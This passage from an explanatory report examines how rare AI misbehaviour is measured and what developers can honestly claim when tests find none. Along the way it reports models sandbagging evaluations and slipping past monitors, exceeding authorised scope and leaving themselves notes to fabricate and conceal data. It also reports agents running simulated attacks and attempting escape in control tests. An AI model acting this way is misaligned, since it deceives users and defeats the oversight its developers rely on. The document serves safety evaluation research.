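Outsiders can't access OpenAI's logs, so the researchers also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that people contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of older models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The WildChat version correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI reports that the WildChat version also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, although the models in the original conversations had never done this. An outside auditor could get a rough idea of a chat model's common faults from old public conversations, but nobody has shown that a public collection would do the same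 for agents.

### Forecasting failures that no test query produced

OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, a slightly rarer behaviour could still occur about 50 times a day. A new kind of misbehaviour must be more common to be detected. For GPT-5.4, the audit covered about 700,000 conversations, and the researchers assumed that it would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, an audit that found no new kinds ruled out only those more common than about one in 35,000.

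Larger samples help slowly, as the rule of three implies. A tester can learn more by measuring the chance that the model misbehaves when it answers a given query once, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the query's *elicitation probability*.

Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, so that *Q*(100) marks the top 1%. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare extremes, suggests a simple form for the tail of many distributions. Applied here, it gives

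−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*<sup>−*k*</sup>,

where *C* and *k* are constants. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks −ln *Q* by the same proportion. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the curve to larger numbers.

Suppose a tester measures the probability *Q* that each of 1,000 queries elicits the behaviour. *Q* is 0.000001 for the query at the top-1% mark and 0.0001 for the one at the top-0.1% mark, so −ln *Q* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. To forecast *Q* for rarer queries, the tester reduces −ln *Q* by another third for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

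| Number of queries | −ln *Q* | Probability for the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |

If the tester had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, the model would almost certainly have behaved well every time. But among 100,000 queries, the worst one should produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries. Adding up the forecast probabilities for all 100,000 gives roughly a 10% chance that the model misbehaves at least once when asked each query once.

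A threefold error in one measurement can change the forecast by a factor of four to six. If the top-0.1% probability were really 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 0.3%, and if it were 0.0003, the forecast would be about 6%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

The tests mostly used requests for information about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, the method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores was too low 72% of the time. However, the average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50.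 If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, where a large factor makes little practical difference.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring propensity. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for a model, such as an assistant for sales or medical work, and used multiple-choice questions to test whether it would seek power, avoid being switched off, or copy itself. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, the forecasts were off by 0.14, only slightly better than a simpler method's 0.18. Multiple-choice answers are also a weak guide to what an agent would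 do.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. It can correct for having too few test queries, but not for having unrepresentative ones. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because the researchers had to be able to check the predictions. A company with billions of queries would be relying on the curve well beyond its tested range.

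### Measuring a tiny probability without waiting for it

The extrapolation needs the elicitation probability of each query, and measuring a probability of one in a million by repeating the query takes a very large number of samples. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one specific wording of a bad answer, which leaves out all the other wordings. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use *importance sampling*, a standard technique for rare events, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

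They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, let the unsafe copy answer, and then correct for the fact that the copy misbehaves too readily. Let *M*(*y*) be the original model's probability of giving answer *y*, *Q*(*y*) the unsafe copy's probability, and *h*(*y*) equal to 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model's chance of a harmful answer is then

*p* = average over the copy's answers of [*M*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)] × *h*(*y*).

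Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy once in two. In the simplest case, each of the copy's harmful answers is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. Out of 500 answers from the copy, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a case. The estimated rate for the original is (250 / 5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. By comparison, 500 answers sampled from the original would include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

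Transluce's propensity bound also compares two models' probabilities, but it averages the logarithms of their ratios, which gives only a lower bound on the probability being measured. Averaging the ratios themselves estimates that probability.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per query and got similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, needing only 500 to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their ordinary sampling also showed how much harmful behavior a small test can miss. The open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, always choosing its most likely words. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

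They also found that rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one insulting request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat the request in general. Estimates from some of the reworded requests reliably predicted the worst cases among the others, but all of the requests came from the same pool.

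The method can underestimate a propensity without warning if the unsafe copy misbehaves differently from the original. Suppose the original sometimes lies by omission, while the copy almost always lies outright. Five hundred answers from the copy may contain no lies by omission, and the estimate will then be too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing some of the original model into the copy and choosing the mixture that gives the most stable estimates. They need access to the model's weights, and they tested only single replies by models that do not reason before answering.

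Outsiders who can only send prompts and read replies have fewer options. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare behaviour in stages in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026). For commercial models, the behaviour was a reply of 20,000 tokens or more. They first sent 1,000 prompts to GPT-5.4 and kept the 10% with the longest replies, all above 3,706 tokens. They then generated new prompts close to those, keeping only ones whose replies also passed 3,706 tokens. Of these, 13.1% produced replies of at least 20,000 tokens, which gives an overall probability of 0.1 × 0.131, or about 1.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, four stages and 3,700 prompts gave a probability of about 0.03%.

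The technique works well for length because a reply can be partly too long, so each stage can build on the last. Deleting a customer's files has no such intermediate steps, unless a grader can score how close the model came. The prompts were also artificial. A program turned random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, and changing the small model that guided this process changed some of the estimates by up to a factor of 100. The figures can be used to compare models on the same odd inputs, but Eshra and colleagues say they are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

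### Situations with no precedent

All of these methods need either a record of real use or a stand-in for it, so none of them can measure behaviour in situations that the record lacks. Williams and colleagues propose to oversample the kinds of conversation that are most likely to go wrong, then correct the rate for the oversampling. This would keep rare types of conversation from getting lost among millions of ordinary ones in a large archive, but it would not help with types that the archive doesn't contain.

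A more capable model will meet such situations because people will give it new work. Someone who used the old model to draft emails may let the new one send them, and later manage a budget. Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from a series of fairly similar chat models and do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities or access. The method is therefore weakest for the releases that worry people most, and works best for small updates, where the previous model's rate is also a good guess.

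With agents, the old record can also stop applying partway through a session. Suppose an earlier agent found a folder locked and went back to the user. Everything recorded after that follows from its decision to stop. A more persistent agent would keep looking for another way in, as OpenAI's long-running model did, and the record doesn't show how the computer would have responded. The simulator then has to invent the responses, and Williams and colleagues note that the original session becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from it.

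Agents also change the world they work in. If an agent sends a colleague a misleading message, its next step depends on whether the colleague believes, questions or reports it. Read-only access to real services can't provide the colleague's response, because the message is never sent. The simulator has to generate one, and that response affects the measured rate. In AISI's supply-chain exercise, many of Astra's runs ended while it was still trying to open a fake account, so the same model might have carried out more attacks in a simulator that made accounts easier to open.

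## What can a developer justifiably claim after a test finds no misbehaviour?

A developer whose model told no lies in a test can make only a limited claim about deception. The claim has to state the behaviour tested, the situations sampled, the share of lies the grader misses, the highest rate of lying consistent with the result, the confidence level, and what the developer assumes about the model recognising the test. The developer cannot conclude that "the model does not deceive", because that would cover every kind of lie in every situation.

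### One claim written out

Suppose the developer of a coding agent wants to know how often its new model falsely tells a user that it has run a check. The developer replays 30,000 sessions, picked at random from last month's traffic with no more than one per customer. A language model grades the new replies, people read every reply it flags, and they find no such lies. To find out how many lies the grader misses, the developer plants 200 among other replies, and the grader catches 160.

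The sample size alone gives an upper bound of one in 10,000, by the rule of three. Each further allowance raises it.

| What the bound allows for | Highest rate not excluded | False claims a day still possible at 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size only | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Also a grader that misses one lie in five | 1 in 8,000 | 1,250 |
| Also doubt about that miss rate | 1 in 6,000 | about 1,700 |
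| Also half of the sessions recognised as tests | 1 in 3,000 | about 3,300 |

The third row is there because 160 out of 200 is itself a sample, and the grader's true catch rate could be as low as about 74%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can accept a 2.5% risk of error about the grader and another 2.5% about the number of sessions. That turns the 3 in the rule of three into about 3.7. The last row supposes that the model behaved well in every session it took for a test, so only the other 15,000 sessions count. In symbols,

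*p* ≤ 3.7 / (*s* × *v* × *n*),

where *n* is the number of sessions, *s* the lowest plausible catch rate and *v* the share of sessions that the model took for real use. The developer can now write:

> In coding sessions like those our customers ran last month, the model falsely claims to have run a check in fewer than one session in 3,000 (95% confidence). We base this on 30,000 replayed sessions without a confirmed case, a grader that caught 160 of 200 planted lies, and the assumption that the model mistook at least half of the sessions for real use.

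The main advantage of this claim over "the model does not deceive" is that a critic can challenge each part separately. For example, the planted lies may be easier to catch than natural ones, or customers may ask the new model for different things. The weakest part is the assumption about the model recognising tests, because nobody can yet check it well. If the model recognised every test session, the test would give no bound.

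The claim also covers only one kind of lie. If a developer makes twenty such claims, each at 95% confidence, one of them may well be wrong. To be 95% confident that all twenty are true, the developer needs 99.75% confidence in each, which takes only about twice as many sessions per claim. So breaking "deception" into many narrow claims is fairly easy. The harder problem is that the list may leave out the kind of lie that matters.

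### What developers write

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". If a grader misses the same share of both models' misbehaviour, its errors cancel out in a comparison like this, so the developer doesn't need to know how large they are.

The same overview gives a reason to doubt that they cancel. It reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Suppose a grader that relies on this reasoning caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's. If both models misbehaved equally often, Astra would be flagged half as often, which is roughly what OpenAI found for the more serious flags in its simulated coding tasks. There is no evidence that this happened, and many harmful actions in coding work are visible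 without the reasoning. But ruling it out would require knowing the grader's miss rate for each model, and the overview gives neither those rates nor an absolute rate. OpenAI's forecasts for ordinary chat come much closer to a bounded claim because they give rates per 100,000 replies.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, describes the model as better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but short of the company's more capable recent models. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin, but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. hugobowne quotes both claims side by side in *Section 4a*. The claims are compatible because risk depends on both how often a model acts harmfully and how much damage each act does. If harmful acts become half as frequent but each does ten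 times the damage, the expected damage is five times larger. A claim that a model is better aligned is therefore about its propensity and can't stand in for a claim about its safety.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly criticises an earlier card that it otherwise praises. It argues that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, that the card underestimates evaluation awareness, and that most of the evaluators come from the same family of models as the one under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods allow, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

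OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It makes no claim about any particular model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block a run. Tracking this would supply the figure the bounded claim most needs, which is how often the model recognises tests. But the guidelines cover only training, not use inside the company or by the public.

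The plainest and most recent wording is in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), which states that during research the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and so relies heavily on restricting what its models can reach.

### A model held back

Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, did find misbehaviour. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October 2026 release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In its November post, OpenAI said it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

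OpenAI could justify waiting without knowing how often customers would create the situations in those tests. The model had already exceeded its authority in at least some situations, and a delay does much less harm than a serious incident.

Misbehaviour in a test can't automatically block a release, because a hard enough search finds some failure in almost any model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, carried out simulated supply-chain attacks in AISI's pre-release tests, and OpenAI released it with extra monitoring. A developer that blocked a release after every failure would either release nothing or stop searching, so it needs to decide before testing which failures, at which rates, would block a release. An outsider would need both models' failure rates on the same tests to judge whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra or the standard had become stricter.

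Holding a model back also only postpones the harder question of what a test that finds no misbehaviour shows. After correcting the model, the developer reruns the tests and hopes to find no misbehaviour. If the correction involved training on the situations where the model misbehaved, good behaviour in those situations is weak evidence that the propensity is gone, because the model may have learned only those cases. The developer needs to test the model in situations that played no part in the correction.

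### Arguments that do not need the propensity to be absent

A developer can argue that a model is safe enough without showing that it never wants to misbehave. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, set out how. *Scheming* in their sense means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

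P(unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome, if it does).

The product is small if any one factor is small enough. A *scheming inability* argument is meant to show that the first factor is small. *Harm inability* and *harm control* arguments are meant to show that the last is small, either because the model could not do serious damage even if nobody tried to stop it, or because safeguards would stop it. The middle factor is the propensity. Balesni and colleagues gave evidence about it only a supporting role because they thought the science was too young. They added that any numbers put into the formula would very probably be miscalibrated, and that nobody had yet confidently met many of the assumptions behind the other arguments.

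In 2024, AISI wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for risks such as an irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability tests were enough.

Google DeepMind worked out the fullest example. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, argue that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming, so a model that lacks either is safe in this respect. The first is *stealth*, the ability to get around oversight, at the level of the top 5% of people. They base this threshold on an analogy with employees, since ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled from sabotaging a company. The second is basic *situational awareness*, meaning that the model understands its own circumstances and can use that understanding.

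Researchers built five stealth challenges and eleven for situational awareness. In one stealth challenge, the model helps a person choose between two job applicants while secretly steering them towards the weaker one. In a typical awareness challenge, a setting in the model's configuration file prevents it from finishing a task, and it has to notice this and change the setting. The researchers told the models to be stealthy or to break the rules, so the tests measure capability. Seven models attempted the challenges, usually 50 times each.

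| Model | Stealth challenges passed | Awareness challenges passed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 of 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 of 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 4 | 1 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0 of 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The paper's headline figures of 2 out of 5 stealth challenges and 3 out of 11 awareness challenges come from different models. The safety case holds as long as a model passes fewer than four stealth challenges *or* fewer than nine awareness challenges, and no model came near either limit. Between them, though, the seven models passed three of the five stealth challenges.

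Phuong and colleagues call the exact thresholds somewhat arbitrary, and some of their human comparison groups had only five or seven people. They tuned their prompts only for the Gemini models. They took no measures against sandbagging, which is a weakness in a test of whether a model can deceive its overseers.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and the case was meant to cover only them and their immediate successors. The same case would be hard to make for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's overview reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected and sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These are different tests, so they don't show how Astra would score on the sixteen challenges, but they are direct evidence about the ability that models must lack for the inability argument to hold.

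That leaves harm control, which has one great advantage over a propensity test. Testers can tell the model to break out and give it every help, because the question is whether the safeguards hold against a model that is trying to escape. They know what extra effort should aim for, as they do in a capability test. OpenAI ran a test of this kind after a faulty configuration gave a research model limited internet access in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company cut its training off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to escape. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, without having to show that the next model had no propensity to escape.

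"No agent can get out" is still a universal claim, and a stronger agent may find a way out that these missed. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One of the weaknesses they found could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

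### How much weight the tests should carry

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) found no principled way to set an upper limit on what a model can do, which supports the view that evaluations should not be a developer's main assurance. Balesni and colleagues take much the same view of propensity. But the failure of a vague claim does not refute a precise one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to one given context, and a claim restricted to coding sessions is limited in the same way.

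Which view is right depends on the harm. For false claims about checks, a rate of one in 3,000 may be tolerable, the developer can sample the relevant situations, and mistakes can be repaired. For an agent with Astra's hacking skill attacking an outside company, the tolerable rate is probably far below anything a test can show, by Kaur's arithmetic. In that case the developer's claim can't rest mainly on the null result, though the result is still worth having.

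A series of outside assessments agreed in November 2026 shows how a null result can fit into a larger argument. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI examining four claims:

- training gave the models no incentive for subversion
- strong tests and adversarial searches do not bring subversion out
- models have not attempted it during use inside the company
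- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

The second and third claims are null results, and both depend on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving traces in its reasoning, finding no attempts is much weaker evidence. OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, so the fourth claim seems the most likely to fail.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the assessments but objects that they are short, that they give assessors far less access than OpenAI's employees have, and that none checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. Three former OpenAI safety researchers are harsher, complaining that the arrangement lets the company hide what it wants to.

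### Who has to prove what

Legislators who want a red line on behaviour have to decide what counts as evidence that a model has crossed it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* lists possible red lines, such as autonomous self-replication and breaking into computer systems. It distinguishes penalties after a breach from requirements before release, such as a certificate based on a safety case.

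Penalties after a breach suit propensity because one verified intrusion proves that the system crossed the line, and nobody has to estimate a rate. But they come after the harm has happened, so the group thinks they may not be enough where the stakes are high. Penalising breaches in simulations would also discourage developers from looking for them, since those that searched hardest would be punished most. A sensible rule would penalise breaches in the real world and require developers to disclose those found in tests.

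A requirement to prove absence before release depends on what the standard is and who has the burden of meeting it. The group calls formal proof the gold standard for software, but no one can supply that for a large model. If the standard is zero violations, no developer can honestly claim to meet it. If it is one violation in a million sessions, the developer in the earlier example needs about 10 million clean sessions, not 30,000. The outcome can also depend on who has the burden. After 30,000 clean sessions, a regulator who had to show that the model violates the rule too often would lose because there isn't a single case, but a developer who had to show that it doesn't would also lose because the true rate could still be more than 300 times too high.

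OpenAI has begun to put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule for alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the September guidelines would have several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. These managers all work for OpenAI, so the company still judges by its own standard.

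Most formal rules avoid this difficulty by using capability as the trigger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only risks that meet several criteria, including measurability, and leaves sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards in a separate research category. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) calls for developers to evaluate propensities as well as capabilities, but it has them define their risk tiers by capability and lets them choose whether to add propensities. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (September 2026) asked on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory US national rules that would also be based on capability.

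According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in December 2026 that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. For the first limit, they would mainly have to prove that people can still monitor the model. Developers could satisfy this rule because they would not have to prove that a propensity is absent. The proposal does not specify who would enforce it. Its main metric, *perplexity*, measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies.

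### Evidence from real use

Monitoring after release avoids two of the bounded claim's weakest assumptions, because the situations are real and the model is not being tested, although it may still suspect that it is. The sample is also much larger. If a monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour found no confirmed case in a day of 10 million sessions, the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate would be about one in 2.7 million, compared with one in 8,000 for the replayed sessions under the same grader. But if the monitor wrongly flagged one session in 10,000, people would have to read 1,000 false alarms a day.

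According to OpenAI's overview, the company monitors all of Astra's work with tools for outside customers, as it does inside the company. Help Net Security reports that the internal system uses about 20% extra computing on the work it monitors. A monitor that can interrupt an agent is a safeguard as well as a measurement, because it limits the damage. But it can't undo a harm that takes seconds, and a lack of alerts is only as informative as the monitor's catch rate against a model that may be getting better at hiding misbehaviour.

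Incident reports are a different kind of evidence. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six of them and promised more. In one, a model that wanted a source to cite in its answer put a research data file online, although nobody had authorised the upload. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes another in which a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user. An incident can qualify for disclosure without causing harm or being part of a wider pattern, so the reports are a useful source of new test scenarios.

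OpenAI's incident reports can't be used to estimate how often misbehaviour occurs, because they describe cases without giving the number of sessions behind them, and OpenAI itself warned against reading them that way. The reports are also incomplete. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them. It also knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose this, on the grounds that it was not a security incident. A month without incident reports is therefore also a null result, and its value depends on how hard the company looked and what it considered worth reporting.
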